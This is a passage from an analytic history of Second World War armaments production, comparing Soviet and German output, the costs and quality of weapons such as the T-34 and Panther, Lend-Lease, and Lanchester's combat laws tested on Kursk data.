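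His objection is stronger for trucks and food than for high-octane fuel, which needed refining equipment that Soviet industry could not have built quickly. Petroleum products made up less than 1 per cent of American aid by value, but replacing them in the middle of the war would have cost far more than their price suggests.

The overall figure of 10 per cent understates the aid's importance, even by value. If military spending had stayed the same without the aid, the government would have had to take the missing goods from civilians. Net imports equalled 11 per cent of everything left for civilian uses in 1942 and 21 per cent in 1943. Cutting civilian supplies by a further fifth in 1943, when consumption per worker was at its lowest, would have been very dangerous.

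Not all of the aid helped to win the war. Industrial goods, vehicles and fuel rose from 41 per cent of deliveries by value in 1941–43 to 55 per cent in 1944–45. Harrison infers that these deliveries included a good deal of industrial equipment that Soviet factories would not install until after the war. The figure of 10 per cent for 1944 therefore overstates the help that reached the war economy in time.

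Harrison also replies that aid helps only a country that can use it. He notes that western aid to sub-Saharan Africa has in recent years also been worth about 5 per cent of the region's income, and that its results have been very uneven, depending on local institutions and infrastructure. American aluminium would have been useless if the Soviet aircraft factories had stopped. The Soviet Union had to survive 1941 mostly on its own resources before large-scale aid could reach it.

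Not Even Past, a public history site, concludes that Lend-Lease came too late to be the decisive factor but sped up the German retreat and saved Soviet lives. This is fair for the large deliveries of 1943 and 1944, but it may undervalue the smaller ones of 1942, because aid worth 5 per cent of national income matters more to an economy with no reserves. Nobody can measure how close the Soviet economy was to collapse, so nobody can say whether it would have collapsed without the 1942 deliveries.

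### Allied and German national incomes

The United States could afford this aid easily. Harrison's 2005 comparison, which corrects a spreadsheet error in his earlier Soviet figures, gives these national incomes:

| Billions of 1990 dollars | 1938 | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 943 | 1,235 | 1,399 | 1,499 |
| Britain | 284 | 316 | 353 | 361 | 346 |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 417 | 274 | 305 | 362 |
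| Germany | 351 | 387 | 417 | 426 | 437 |

In 1943 the Soviet Union produced 15 per cent of the three Allies' combined income but supplied 46 per cent of their troops. The American government could save American and British lives by sending goods to an army already fighting Germany. Soviet leaders suspected that it would send just enough to keep their soldiers fighting while it delayed its own invasion of France.

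Germany's economy was about 40 per cent larger than the Soviet Union's in 1943, and Germany put at least as large a share of it into the war. Times Higher Education's *Costly cogs of war* (1998) puts both countries' shares at about two-thirds, compared with more than half in Britain and close to half in the United States. Harrison's own figure for the Soviet Union is 61 per cent, and Overy's for Germany is 71 per cent. At those last two rates, Germany spent about 300 billion dollars on the war in 1943, nearly as much as the entire Soviet national income, while the Soviet Union spent about 186 billion, including aid.

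The Soviet Union nevertheless built more than twice as many tanks as Germany in 1943 and 50 percent more combat aircraft. Germany was also paying for submarines, air defence and other fronts, and incomes in 1990 dollars are only a rough guide to what each country could spend on weapons. But Soviet factories had also cut weapon prices to an average of about three-fifths of their 1940 level by 1943.

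## Design and cost records: standardization and long production runs

Soviet weapon prices fell during the war because each weapon took fewer hours to make. The state set the prices, so their fall alone does not prove that labour was saved. But Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, published some of the working hours in 1948, and Harrison finds that documents from the once-secret archives broadly confirm them. Soviet factories saved this labour largely by making a few designs in very long production runs. German firms could do this too, as the Ju 88 programme had already shown.

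### Hours and prices

The table gives the average hours needed to make one unit. Its numbers come from an online forum post, *Looking for man hour cost of helicopters planes ships and other stuff*, in which a user copied a table from Harrison's book *Accounting for War*.

| Hours per unit | 1941 | 1943 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pe-2 bomber | 25,300 | 13,200 | 48% |
| Il-4 bomber | 20,000 | 12,500 | 38% |
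| Il-2 ground-attack aircraft | 9,500 | 5,900 | 38% |
| KV heavy tank | 14,600 | 7,200 | 51% |
| T-34 medium tank | 8,000 | 3,700 | 54% |
| Divisional gun | 2,200 | 600 | 73% |
| 76 mm regimental gun | 1,200 | 800 | 33% |
| Heavy machine gun | 642 | 329 | 49% |
| Rifle | 12 | 9 | 25% |
| 1,000 pistol cartridges | 13 | 10.8 | 17% |

Labour savings were generally larger for complicated weapons than for simple ones, as learning effects would predict. Voznesensky wrote of reductions of 50, 60 or even 70 per cent in many branches of munitions work (Harrison 1989, *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*). These figures describe the best cases, since the labour needed fell by half or more for only three of the ten items in the table. Some published savings may be overstated. For the 152 mm howitzer, one series falls by 47 per cent between 1941 and 1943, but another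 falls by only 27 per cent between 1941 and 1944.

Value added per hour in Soviet engineering and metalworking as a whole more than doubled between 1940 and 1944. Harrison's index rises from 100 in 1940 to 104 in 1941, 182 in 1942, 198 in 1943 and 213 in 1944. Productivity had not fallen in 1941, so the later gains were not just a recovery from a bad year, as part of the German rise was. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement had come by 1942, when the army needed weapons most. People also worked longer hours, so value added per worker almost tripled.

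Harrison's 1989 estimate for munitions alone is a little lower, with output per hour in 1944 at most 1.95 times the 1940 level, even though he chose assumptions that favoured munitions workers. He chose them to test whether productivity had fallen in civilian industry, which he calculated as a remainder. Much of the gain in industry as a whole came from moving people into arms factories. If the mix of civilian and munitions workers had stayed the same, average output per hour would have risen by 15 per cent between 1940 and 1944 instead of 39.

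Other countries made similar gains. Output per munitions worker rose by about half in Britain between 1940 and early 1944, and at least doubled in Germany between 1941 and 1944. Harrison attributes the gains in every country at war to factories moving from small batches to large series and using spare capacity and their workers' leisure time. The Soviet Union was unusual mainly in how early it made most of its gains.

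Average hours per weapon can also fall without any change to the design, if the worst factories catch up with the best. In January 1942 the commissar for the tank industry reprimanded his directors for neglecting production methods, in an order translated in Tank Archives' *Man Hours* (2019). The T-60 light tank took 2,500 hours at factory No. 37 and 4,700 at No. 264. The V-2 diesel engine, which powered both the T-34 and the KV, took 600 hours at No. 75, 1,800 at the Kirov works and 2,700 at No. 76. Some plants may have bought in parts that others made themselves, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than four to one. If the two T-60 plants had been making equal numbers, reducing No. 264's hours to No. 37's level would have cut their average by 31 per cent.

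### What made the T-34 cheaper

Tank Archives' *T-34 Prices* (2018) lists the tank's prices at different factories, in thousands of roubles. The 1944 and 1945 prices are for the T-34-85, a version with a larger gun.

| Factory | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 183, Kharkov, then Nizhny Tagil | 433 | 252 | 162 | 137 | 142 | 135 |
| No. 112, Gorky | – | 286 | 210 | 179 | 175 | 170 |
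| Stalingrad Tractor Works | – | 309 | 179 | – | – | – |
| Kirov works, Chelyabinsk | – | – | 200 | 176 | – | – |
| Uralmash, Sverdlovsk | – | – | 212 | 174 | – | – |
| No. 174, Omsk | – | – | 313 | 211 | 178 | 180 |

The price of the T-34 fell at every factory, and fell fastest soon after a factory started production. Factory No. 183 had been building the tank longest and nearly always charged the least. No. 174, which had moved twice, charged almost twice as much as No. 183 in 1942. These differences fit a learning curve, although No. 183 also had the advantage of building more T-34s than any other plant.

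Popular accounts say that the cost of a T-34 halved during the war. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives a fall from 269,000 roubles in 1941 to 135,000 in 1943. Military Review's *On the cost of the T-34* gives the same figures but dates the second to 1945. The first figure looks like an average across factories. The second matches the price at Factory No. 183 alone, according to an official report translated in Tank Archives' *Tank Costs, 1943* (2017), which lists a price of 162,000 roubles for the other four factories. The average price must therefore have fallen by between 40 and 50 per cent from 1941 to 1943.

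The Nizhny Tagil T-34's price of 135,000 roubles also excluded the gun and optics, which cost another 25,600. The hull and turret accounted for 45,000 and the engine for 27,000. The KV-1S heavy tank's engine cost the same, but its hull and turret cost 65,000 roubles and the armed tank about 257,000. Five armed KV-1S tanks therefore cost about as much as eight armed T-34s.

Soviet engineers made the T-34 cheaper mostly by removing parts. Weapons and Warfare reports that they simplified 770 parts and eliminated more than 5,600 between 1941 and 1943. They also used presses to stamp some turret parts, which is why Emel'ianov's managers at Chelyabinsk were in such a hurry to install theirs. The same site describes workers at Nizhny Tagil welding hulls underwater to cool them faster. This is almost certainly a garbled account of submerged-arc welding, in which a machine makes the weld under a layer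 of powdered flux. Such machines could do the work of skilled welders, whom the evacuated plants lacked.

The factory prices do not show how much stamping, machine welding and simpler parts each saved, but their combined effect was large. If the saving of 4,300 hours per tank applied at Nizhny Tagil, which built about 600 T-34s a month, it came to 2.6 million hours a month, the work of about 11,000 people on a 55-hour week.

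In 1943 a T-34 with a radio cost 4,500 roubles more than one without, or about 3 per cent. The saving was so small that factories probably left radios out because there were not enough of them. Harrison writes that the Soviet army suffered heavily from poor communications between its front-line units and their commanders, and it later imported large numbers of radios and field telephones from the United States.

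Factories also put less work into finish. Weapons and Warfare calls the paintwork very bad and the welds often crude. Poor paint hardly matters on a tank that may last only a few months, but a bad weld can. The army's inspectors could refuse faulty tanks, which gave managers a reason to cut work on appearance before work on strength. The trial reports are needed to judge how well this worked.

Other weapons became cheaper as well. According to Military Review, the price of an Il-4 bomber fell from 800,000 roubles in 1941 to 380,000 in 1945, and that of a Shpagin submachine gun from 500 to 148. The site also converts German tank prices into roubles at the 1940 exchange rate, putting a Panzer III without its weapons at about 204,000 roubles. But neither currency traded freely, so the converted prices are weak evidence of which tank took more work to build.

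### Seventy production runs

Soviet factories built 142,756 aircraft between 1941 and 1945. Harrison counts 23 models and 34 factories. Because some factories shared a model and many built more than one, these made up 70 separate production runs. The average run was about 2,000 aircraft, but the eight longest runs were far above it:

| Model | Factory | Aircraft built | Share of all Soviet aircraft |
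|---|---|---|---|
| Il-2 | No. 18 | 15,099 | 11% |
| Il-2 | No. 1 | 11,929 | 8% |
| U-2 | No. 387 | 11,403 | 8% |
| Yak-9 | No. 153 | 11,237 | 8% |
| Pe-2 | No. 22 | 10,058 | 7% |
| La-5 | No. 21 | 9,229 | 6% |
| Il-2 | No. 30 | 8,865 | 6% |
| Yak-1 | No. 292 | 8,534 | 6% |

These eight runs produced three-fifths of all the aircraft, and the other 62 averaged about 900 each. Harrison describes this as a core of mass production surrounded by many smaller runs. The core matters more for costs because most aircraft came from it. Weighting each run by its output raises the average from 2,000 aircraft to at least 7,100. If hours per aircraft fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, the last Il-2 at No. 18 would have taken two-fifths as many hours as the 900th.

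Counting aircraft slightly overstates this concentration, since the U-2 was a small, simple biplane. Some of the runs were also less continuous than they look. Between 1940 and 1942 the share of the aircraft industry east of the Urals rose from 7 to 77 per cent, so several factories must have stopped work, moved and resumed building the same aircraft in another city.

Soviet Factory No. 18 alone built more Il-2s than all the German firms together built Ju 88s. At least five firms assembled the roughly 14,000 Ju 88s, an average of at most 2,800 each. German runs were longer for parts than for whole aircraft, but Soviet factories still concentrated production more.

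Soviet factories still needed more labour for each aircraft than Junkers did. In 1943 a Pe-2 took 13,200 hours, while a Ju 88, a larger twin-engined bomber, took Junkers about 7,000. The comparison is rough because Junkers bought in many parts, whereas Soviet arms factories, according to Harrison, had to make more of their own tools, instruments and semi-finished goods as the war went on. Even so, it is hard to read these figures as evidence that Soviet aircraft workers were more productive than those at the best German firm. Long runs probably helped the poorer Soviet industry make up for its inexperienced workers and lack of equipment.

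### The campaign for interchangeable parts

Long runs require parts that fit together without adjustment. In a craft workshop, a skilled fitter can file each part until it fits the next. This works for small batches, but it is slow, and a spare part from another factory may not fit.

In Soviet arms factories of the early 1930s, engineers and craftsmen still made small improvements to designs that Moscow had approved. Harrison points out that these changes kept interrupting production, which raised costs. They also meant that an army mechanic could never be sure that a ball from one factory would fit a socket from another.

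In 1935 the government told 67 leading arms factories to switch to a new set of standard drawings within the year. The drawings were meant to make parts interchangeable between factories and reduce the need for highly skilled workers. By early September, the makers of guns and ammunition had only partly converted 29 of their 139 products and had not started on the rest. Managers warned that they would have to stop production to finish the job. The head of the armaments industry told one director to put his output plan first and use the current drawings if the new ones were not ready.

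The Soviet aircraft industry was introducing 13 new types in 1934 and 1935, and in the first ten months of 1935 it delivered only 859 of the 1,334 aircraft planned. The army received fewer weapons in 1935 than in 1934, though deliveries recovered strongly in 1936. Changing drawings and models at the same time reduced output, but in peacetime the government could tolerate a year of low deliveries.

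Harrison sees this campaign as part of a long attack on craft work. It began with the destruction of rural handicrafts in 1929–30 and a revolt of young factory workers against older craftsmen, which the regime encouraged. The Stakhanov movement of 1935–36, which celebrated workers who broke output records, put more pressure on craft rules, and the purges of 1937–38 followed. The purges may have removed some opponents of mass production, but Harrison also lists them among the likely causes of the fall in Soviet productivity before the war.

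By 1941 most Soviet defence factories had changed to standard designs and interchangeable parts. This must have helped when plants with few experienced workers had to take over production of the T-34 at short notice. But plants working from the same drawings still used different methods, as the tank commissar's figures for January 1942 show.

### Why Germany made more types of weapon

In 1944 Germany was still making many more types of most weapons than the Soviet Union. Harrison compares the Soviet numbers with Overy's for Germany before and after Speer's reforms of early 1944:

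| Types in production, 1944 | Germany, January | Germany, after the reforms | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Anti-tank guns | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Anti-aircraft guns | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Tanks and armoured vehicles | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Aircraft | 42 | 5 | 18 |

Harrison thinks the January gap is too large to come from different definitions, and he is probably right. Definitions still matter a great deal. Overy also writes that Germany at one point had 425 aircraft models and variants in production, ten times the number in the table. He counts 151 makes of lorry in the German army in the middle of the war, but many may have been captured.

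A count of types also gives the same weight to an aircraft built in dozens as to one built in thousands. The Soviet Union had 18 types of aircraft in production in 1944, but most of its output came from a few long runs. Harrison has no table of German runs to compare with the Soviet one, so Germany may have concentrated its production more than its number of types suggests.

The reforms came too late to explain much of the German ramp, because total armaments output had already more than doubled by February 1944. Dropping a type could quickly free workers and materials for other weapons, but savings from longer runs build up more slowly, and German output peaked that July. The German case shows that a country can multiply its output while still making too many types, but not how much more Germany could have built if it had cut them in 1941.

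Overy and Harrison agree that Germany was late to adopt mass production but disagree about why. Overy blames both a bureaucratic command economy that could not adapt and armed forces that wanted too many specialized weapons and kept changing them. Overy contrasts this with American and Soviet "productionism" in *Why the Allies Won*, as quoted by Harrison. He also collected wartime evidence that German officials knew how much this variety cost.

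Harrison accepts the evidence about variety but not that bureaucracy explains it. Both countries bought weapons through bureaucracies, and in both the military had real influence over what industry made. The Soviet military was willing to give up some variety and technical refinement for large numbers of cheap, sturdy weapons, while the German military was not. Harrison sees this as a difference in policy rather than in economic system.

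He adds that craft traditions had survived better in German industry. The Nazi regime courted skilled workers and expanded apprenticeships. Half a million apprentices were still training in engineering towards the end of the war. Abelshauser, whose research Harrison uses here, thinks these skills helped the German economy recover after 1945.

Soviet planning was chaotic in 1941 and 1942, so better administration can hardly have been the Soviet advantage. This supports Harrison against Overy's explanation. But policy and system are harder to separate than Harrison suggests. His own earlier work describes a Soviet military with no political independence, under civilian leaders who had complete authority over rearmament. Soviet generals may have accepted fewer types of weapon partly because they could not insist on more. The German services' preference for variety was a matter of policy, but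 they could act on it because they had separate procurement offices.

The Ju 88 fits neither historian's account well. The German air ministry was a bureaucracy with every fault Overy describes, yet in 1938 it made much of the aircraft industry work on this single bomber. A command economy could evidently standardize production when its leaders wanted to.

The Ju 88 programme is also evidence against a strong version of Harrison's argument about craft traditions. Its firms cut the labour hours needed per aircraft even though their workforce was constantly changing. Craft habits may have mattered more in tank and gun factories, but they did not prevent mass production of aircraft, the largest branch of German armaments.

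Harrison's argument about procurement policy fits this evidence best. Under the same economic system, the air ministry gave Junkers a long production run but disrupted work at Heinkel and Henschel by changing their orders.

The weapon counts also fit this reading. In 1942 the Soviet lead was much smaller in combat aircraft, where Germany had standardized early, than in tanks or guns. This is weak evidence, because Germany also gave aircraft a larger share of its resources.

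### The price of freezing a design

A factory that never changes its product can make it very cheaply, but the weapon will eventually become obsolete. According to Harrison, the main disadvantage of the Soviet approach was that the army had fewer kinds of weapon to choose from and that it was difficult to interrupt a long run to improve one. Factory No. 292, for example, kept building the Yak-1 fighter until 1944, although No. 153 was already making the newer Yak-9.

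Soviet designers limited the damage by changing one part of a weapon at a time. They built the country's tanks and self-propelled guns on three chassis, those of the KV, the T-34 and the light T-70. According to Weapons and Warfare, they accepted a change only if it made a vehicle simpler or cheaper to build. There were exceptions, since at Factory No. 174 in 1943 a T-34 with a radio and a commander's cupola (a raised lookout on the turret roof) cost about 5 per cent more than an ordinary one.

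The T-34-85 was a much bigger change, but the factories could keep most of what they had learned because the chassis stayed largely the same. At No. 183 the new tank cost 4 per cent more in 1944 than the old one had in 1943, and by the first half of 1945 it was slightly cheaper. No. 174 built both versions in 1944 and charged only 1.4 per cent more for the new one. These prices probably exclude the larger gun, which would make the full cost of the improvement higher. Total Soviet output of tanks and self-propelled guns rose by about a fifth in 1944, so the change did not cause a lasting loss of production.

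## Trials and battle records: numbers against quality

By 1943, building a T-34 took less than half the labour it had in 1941, but this saving was useful only if the tank worked when it reached the front. American trials and Soviet inspection records show many faulty weapons, especially in 1942, most of which the Red Army accepted anyway. German designers made nearly the opposite choice with the Panther and the Tiger, which were formidable in combat but often needed repair. How many weaker tanks it takes to offset a better one depends partly on how they fight, and neither numbers nor quality helps much without fuel and trained crews.

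### The T-34 at Aberdeen

The Soviet government sent a T-34 and a KV-1 to the United States, where the army tested them at the Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Military Review's *Testing of the T-34 and KV at the Aberdeen Proving Ground* dates the trial to May 1942, though Lost History's *Evaluation of the T-34 and KV Tanks* says the Americans received the tanks only at the end of that year. One of the T-34's tracks broke after about 60 kilometres. The engine failed beyond repair after 343 kilometres because dust had got past the air filter and ruined the pistons and cylinders.

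Soviet engineers blamed the Americans for not cleaning the filter, in a reply translated in Tank Archives' *Aberdeen* (2013). In very dusty conditions, crews had to clean and oil it every two or three hours. Even then it stopped only 79.6 per cent of the dust, compared with 99.4 per cent for the filter that factories fitted from 1942, so the older filter let through 34 times as much. The breakdown is therefore poor evidence about later T-34s but fair evidence about early ones, since a filter that needs so much care is a serious weakness in an army with many half-trained crews.

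The trial's bad reputation comes partly from a summary that a Soviet intelligence agent obtained at Aberdeen. The US War Department's official report was more favourable, judging by the excerpts in Tank Archives' *Aberdeen Feedback* (2021). The testers complained that the cooling water boiled, the clutch slipped and the tracks lasted only about 600 miles. But they found the gunsights excellent, the firepower comparable to the M4 Sherman's, and movement on bad roads better than American tanks'. They concluded that both Soviet tanks were mainly good designs, "well suited for production with semi-skilled labour".

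One T-34 cannot represent thousands, and it is unclear whether this one was better or worse than average. According to Military Review, the Urals tank works had orders to supply reference samples. According to Tank Archives (2013), however, American officers came to suspect that they had been given overhauled tanks.

American metallurgists later examined more Soviet tanks, some recovered in Germany and some captured in Korea. Hurlich (1953), in *Review of Soviet Ordnance Metallurgy*, describes the same faults in all of them. Many welds were shallow, porous or cracked. American inspectors would have rejected the bow casting of the Aberdeen T-34. In firing trials in the United States, the very hard Soviet armour was often easier to penetrate than American armour, although Soviet engineers believed it resisted shells better.

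The design made up for some of the bad workmanship. The armour plates interlocked, so the joints carried much of the stress and the welds often did little more than hold the plates together. On one T-34, somebody had covered a crack several feet long with a thin bead of new weld, but a shell penetrated the armour before the crack made any difference.

Hurlich considered the tanks rugged and fit for battle, and thought they took far fewer hours of labour to build than comparable American ones. He had no figures, but said a comparison would be very interesting.

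### What the Soviet army accepted

The army's own inspectors, known as military agents, saw every tank before it left the factory. By 1940 they and their staff numbered more than 20,000. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly*, reproduce their results for Factory No. 183 at Nizhny Tagil, the largest producer of T-34s:

| Factory No. 183 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
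| Tanks accepted with no defects, % | 7 | 14 | 29 | 49 |
| Average defects per tank accepted | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Tanks the agent had to test again, % | 36 | 14 | 5 | 5 |

Over the whole war, the quality of the factory's tanks improved while their price fell, because better methods and more practice reduced both defects and cost. In 1942, though, the rush to restart production lowered quality just when the army most needed tanks. Factory No. 174 in Omsk, the most expensive producer of T-34s, also had one of the worst quality records. In August 1943 only 4.5 per cent of the tanks it presented for inspection were free of defects.

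The agents could refuse a tank, but they could not buy from a competitor, and their superiors were responsible for getting enough tanks to the front. Factories therefore repaired the worst vehicles and presented them again, and the army took the rest with their faults. In July 1943 it accepted 99 per cent of the tanks that industry supplied. Agents were even more lenient about deadlines. They often signed reports that counted part of the next month's production, which makes Soviet monthly figures less reliable than annual ones.

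In the summer of 1942, army units reported that one in ten new tanks from Factory No. 183 needed repair on reaching the front. The factory's military agent believed that units were reporting only a quarter of the defects. A senior officer recalled a battle near Stalingrad in which the two sides had similar numbers of tanks, but only about 100 of the 400 Soviet tanks took part. If he remembered correctly, counting every Soviet tank would have overstated the number that fought about fourfold.

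Technical faults accounted for 12 per cent of Soviet tank losses over the whole war, according to figures that Markevich and Harrison take from Ermolov. Perfect workmanship could therefore have prevented at most about an eighth of the losses. It would also have put more tanks into each battle, an effect that loss figures do not measure.

### Aircraft built in haste

Soviet aircraft factories took greater risks, often starting mass production before the design had been fully tested. In *The Aviation Industry of the USSR on the Eve*, Alekseenko traces most of the trouble to engines. The MiG fighter went into production in May 1940, while its first prototypes were still in factory flight tests and before its new engine had passed bench tests. Seven engines failed in the three prototypes between March and August. When war came, none of the engines in the new combat aircraft had passed a 50-hour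 flight test. Only one in 15 of the new fighters had a radio, and engine interference made those radios almost useless.

In March 1942, 36.7 per cent of the aircraft at the front and in home air defence were out of order. Workshops returned between 5,500 and 6,000 aircraft a month to service, but about 4,500, roughly two and a half months' output of combat aircraft, remained unrepaired from one month to the next. The air force lacked spare parts and engines, and it had to maintain 30 different types, many of them old. Long production runs of a few models could not help much until the older aircraft had gone.

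The government then made industry supply more spares, and by early 1945 the share of defective aircraft had fallen to 8.4 per cent. By May it had more than doubled, to 17.8 per cent, as new fighters such as the La-7 arrived with new faults. Alekseenko considered that these fighters performed well enough in the air to justify the extra repairs. They could outfly their German opponents at low and medium heights, which earlier Soviet fighters generally could not.

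The best-known failure came in early summer 1943, shortly before the battle of Kursk, when the plywood covering on the wings of new Yak fighters cracked and began to peel off in flight. The designer, Aleksandr Yakovlev, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin summoned him and a deputy minister and accused them of doing Hitler's work. A poor lacquer had failed to protect the wood from the weather. By Yakovlev's account, repair teams fixed several hundred aircraft within a few weeks. One bad material had grounded much of a long production run, which is a risk of standardization.

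### Panthers and Tigers

The Panther was Germany's main answer to the T-34. It weighed about 45 tonnes, had thick, sloping frontal armour, and carried a gun that could destroy a T-34 from well outside the T-34's effective range. The Tiger was heavier, at 57 tonnes, and had an 88 mm gun. Germany rushed the Panther into service, as the Soviet Union had done with its fighters, and the results were similar.

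About 200 Panthers went into action at Kursk from 5 July 1943. A German report on the evening of 10 July described their condition:

| Condition | Panthers |
|---|---|
| Ready for action at the front | 10 |
| Total losses | 25 |
| Under repair after hits or mines | 56 |
| Under repair after mechanical breakdowns | 44 |
| Repaired and returning to the front | about 40 |
| Not yet recovered | about 25 |

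Soviet guns and mines had put more of the Panthers out of action than breakdowns had, but the 44 breakdowns in less than a week still amounted to more than a fifth of the force. The popular story that the tanks simply broke down is therefore only half right. German engineers later fixed many of the faults, but not the weak final drive, the gearing that turns the tracks. The French army, which used captured Panthers after the war, found that it lasted about 150 kilometres on average. The T-34 at Aberdeen had gone more than twice as far before its engine failed.

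Neither converted prices nor reported labour hours give a reliable comparison of the Panther and Tiger with the T-34. Comparisons with other German tanks are more reliable. At the prices usually quoted, which exclude weapons, a Panzer IV, the standard German medium tank, cost about 103,000 marks, a Panther 117,000 and a Tiger 251,000. The Panther cost only about 13 per cent more than the Panzer IV, which it was meant to replace, while the Tiger cost about two and a half times as much as a Panzer IV.

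### Why a loss ratio does not measure a tank

Official Soviet figures published in the 1990s put the army's permanent losses at 96,500 tanks and self-propelled guns. German records become patchy towards the end of the war, but estimates of German losses on the eastern front range from about 25,000 to 33,000. The Soviet Union therefore lost three or four armoured vehicles for every German one.

This ratio does not measure the quality of the tanks. It was highest in 1941, when the Soviet army lost about seven tanks for each German loss, although its tanks compared best with German ones that year. By 1943 the ratio had fallen below four to one, even though the Panther and Tiger, the first German tanks that could match the T-34, were in action.

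Most of the Soviet tanks lost in 1941 were old light models, but the army did not lack modern ones. Operation Barbarossa's *The T-34 in WWII* estimates that 957 T-34s were in service when Germany invaded and that another 1,792 entered service by the end of the year. In a matching passage, Globe at War calculates that the army fielded slightly more T-34s in 1941 than Germany had armoured vehicles capable of fighting them. Including the KVs raises the ratio to 1.7 to 1. Two divisions of one corps had 238 T-34s and 114 KVs between them, contrary to apologists' claims that the tanks were scattered in small groups.

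In 1941 the Soviet army had more tanks than the Germans, and its newest models were better, yet it came close to defeat. Harrison attributes this to German advantages in surprise, experience, confidence and military organization, which almost made up for Germany's smaller numbers. A trained crew with a radio and a commander who knows where the enemy is can beat a better tank whose crew lacks these advantages.

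The air war supports the same conclusion. By Alekseenko's figures, the Soviet Union lost 16,620 combat aircraft in the last six months of 1941, while Germany lost 3,827 on the eastern front. Most of the Soviet aircraft were obsolete, but German pilots also caught hundreds of them on the ground on the first day of the invasion.

A force attacking a prepared position usually loses more tanks than the defender, whichever side has the better tanks. Anti-tank guns, mines and aircraft also destroyed many tanks on both sides, so the ratio of losses does not show how well the tanks performed against each other.

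The side that holds the battlefield can tow its damaged tanks away and repair them. By 10 July 1943, an eighth of the Panthers at Kursk were total losses, but only a twentieth were ready for action. The loss returns therefore make the Panther look much more resilient than the readiness report does. When the German army retreated in the following weeks, it had to abandon or blow up many damaged Panthers, which then became losses too. In 1941 the retreating Soviet army had likewise left behind tanks that needed only fuel or a spare part.

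### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed a simple way to weigh numbers against quality during the First World War. Suppose that *R* Soviet tanks fight *G* German ones, and that *r* and *g* measure how effective one tank of each side is. If every tank can see the enemy and choose a target, each side loses tanks at a rate that depends on how many opponents are firing:

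d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. Under this square law, the sides are evenly matched when *rR*² = *gG*². A larger force benefits both from having more guns firing and from spreading the enemy's fire over more targets.

The linear law applies when tanks fight a series of duels, or fire into an area without seeing their targets. In an area, more targets also mean more hits, so losses depend on the product of the two forces:

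d*R*/d*t* = −*gRG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rRG*

Now *rR* − *gG* stays constant, and the sides are evenly matched when *rR* = *gG*.

If 400 Soviet tanks fight 100 German ones, each German tank must be 4 times as effective as a Soviet tank to make the fight even under Lanchester's linear law, and 16 times as effective under his square law. If each is only 4 times as effective, the two sides wipe each other out under the linear law. Under the square law, the Soviet force destroys all 100 German tanks and still has about 346 of its own, the square root of 400² − 4 × 100².

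The same reasoning applies to money. Five armed KV-1S heavy tanks cost about as much as eight armed T-34s. To be worth its price, a KV-1S therefore had to be 1.6 times as effective as a T-34 under the linear law and 2.6 times as effective under the square law.

Soldiers made similar estimates without equations. Alekseenko reports that Yak pilots near Stalingrad in late 1942 thought they needed two aircraft for each of the new German Bf 109G-2s. That would make the German fighter twice as effective under one law and four times as effective under the other, so which law is right matters a great deal when deciding what to build.

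### Testing the laws on Kursk

Kursk is one of the few battles with good enough records to test the laws. The Dupuy Institute, an American group that studies military history, assembled daily figures for both sides in the southern part of the battle. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, looked for the versions of the equations that best reproduced each day's losses. They also tried a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own size.

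None of the three laws fitted well, and none was consistently better than the others. With suitable values for effectiveness, they all gave about the same result. Versions that held effectiveness constant from day to day did not fit very well either. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says more bluntly that the equations failed when tested on the institute's data.

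Other choices of data give somewhat different results. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) tested the equations on the same database. When Dinges and Lucas counted only the forces fighting each day, the linear law explained 62 per cent of the variation in losses and the square law only 29 per cent. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) rejects both laws for the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, even after adding air attacks.

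These tests weaken the basic idea less than they seem to. The ratio between the two armies changes little during a battle of about two weeks, so the data can hardly separate a law based on numbers from one based on their squares. Losses also varied with things the equations leave out, such as minefields and whether a unit was attacking that day. But the results do not justify using the square law to claim that a fourfold advantage in tanks was worth sixteen. If anything, the data for Kursk fit the smaller figure better.

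### German fighters in 1944

Both laws count only weapons that fight. In 1944 Germany built far more fighters than before, under the emergency programme of the Jägerstab, but could not turn most of them into fighting power. The table sets output beside the other things an air force needs; the figures for fuel, training and strength are approximate:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft built per month | 1,323 (February 1944) | 3,538 (September 1944) |
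| Aviation fuel produced per month, tons | 175,000 (April 1944) | 10,000 at most (September 1944) |
| Flying hours in a pilot's training | 240 (until autumn 1942) | 110 (late 1944) |
| Single-engine fighters in service | 1,900 (early September 1944) | 3,300 (mid-November 1944) |

Fuel was the tightest limit. American bombers began a sustained attack on the synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, just as aircraft output was surging. If the air force had given all of September's fuel to the aircraft built that month, each would have received less than three tons, enough to fill a Bf 109 fighter about ten times. Stocks kept the air force flying for a while but were nearly gone by the autumn. The shortage also affected factories, which, according to the Bombing Survey, cut the final running-in of a new aircraft engine from two hours to half an hour in August.

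The shortage of pilots had begun earlier. In the first five months of 1944, Germany lost about as many fighter pilots as it had in service at any one time. Schools shortened their courses to replace them, and the lack of fuel then cut flying time further. New British and American pilots had at least three times as many flying hours as new German pilots. Poorly trained pilots crashed more often and were easier to shoot down, which further increased the need for replacements.

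The number of fighters in service rose by about 1,400 in ten weeks that autumn. Factories built more than 6,000 fighters in that time, so at least three-quarters of them only replaced losses or never reached a unit, and many of those that did reach one stayed on the ground.

A better mix of production would have helped only a little. Building fewer fighters would have saved labour and aluminium, but Germany could not have used those resources to replace the bombed fuel plants or to train a pilot in a few weeks. By the summer of 1944, Germany could gain more from making each flight more effective than from adding another aircraft.

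### The case for German quality

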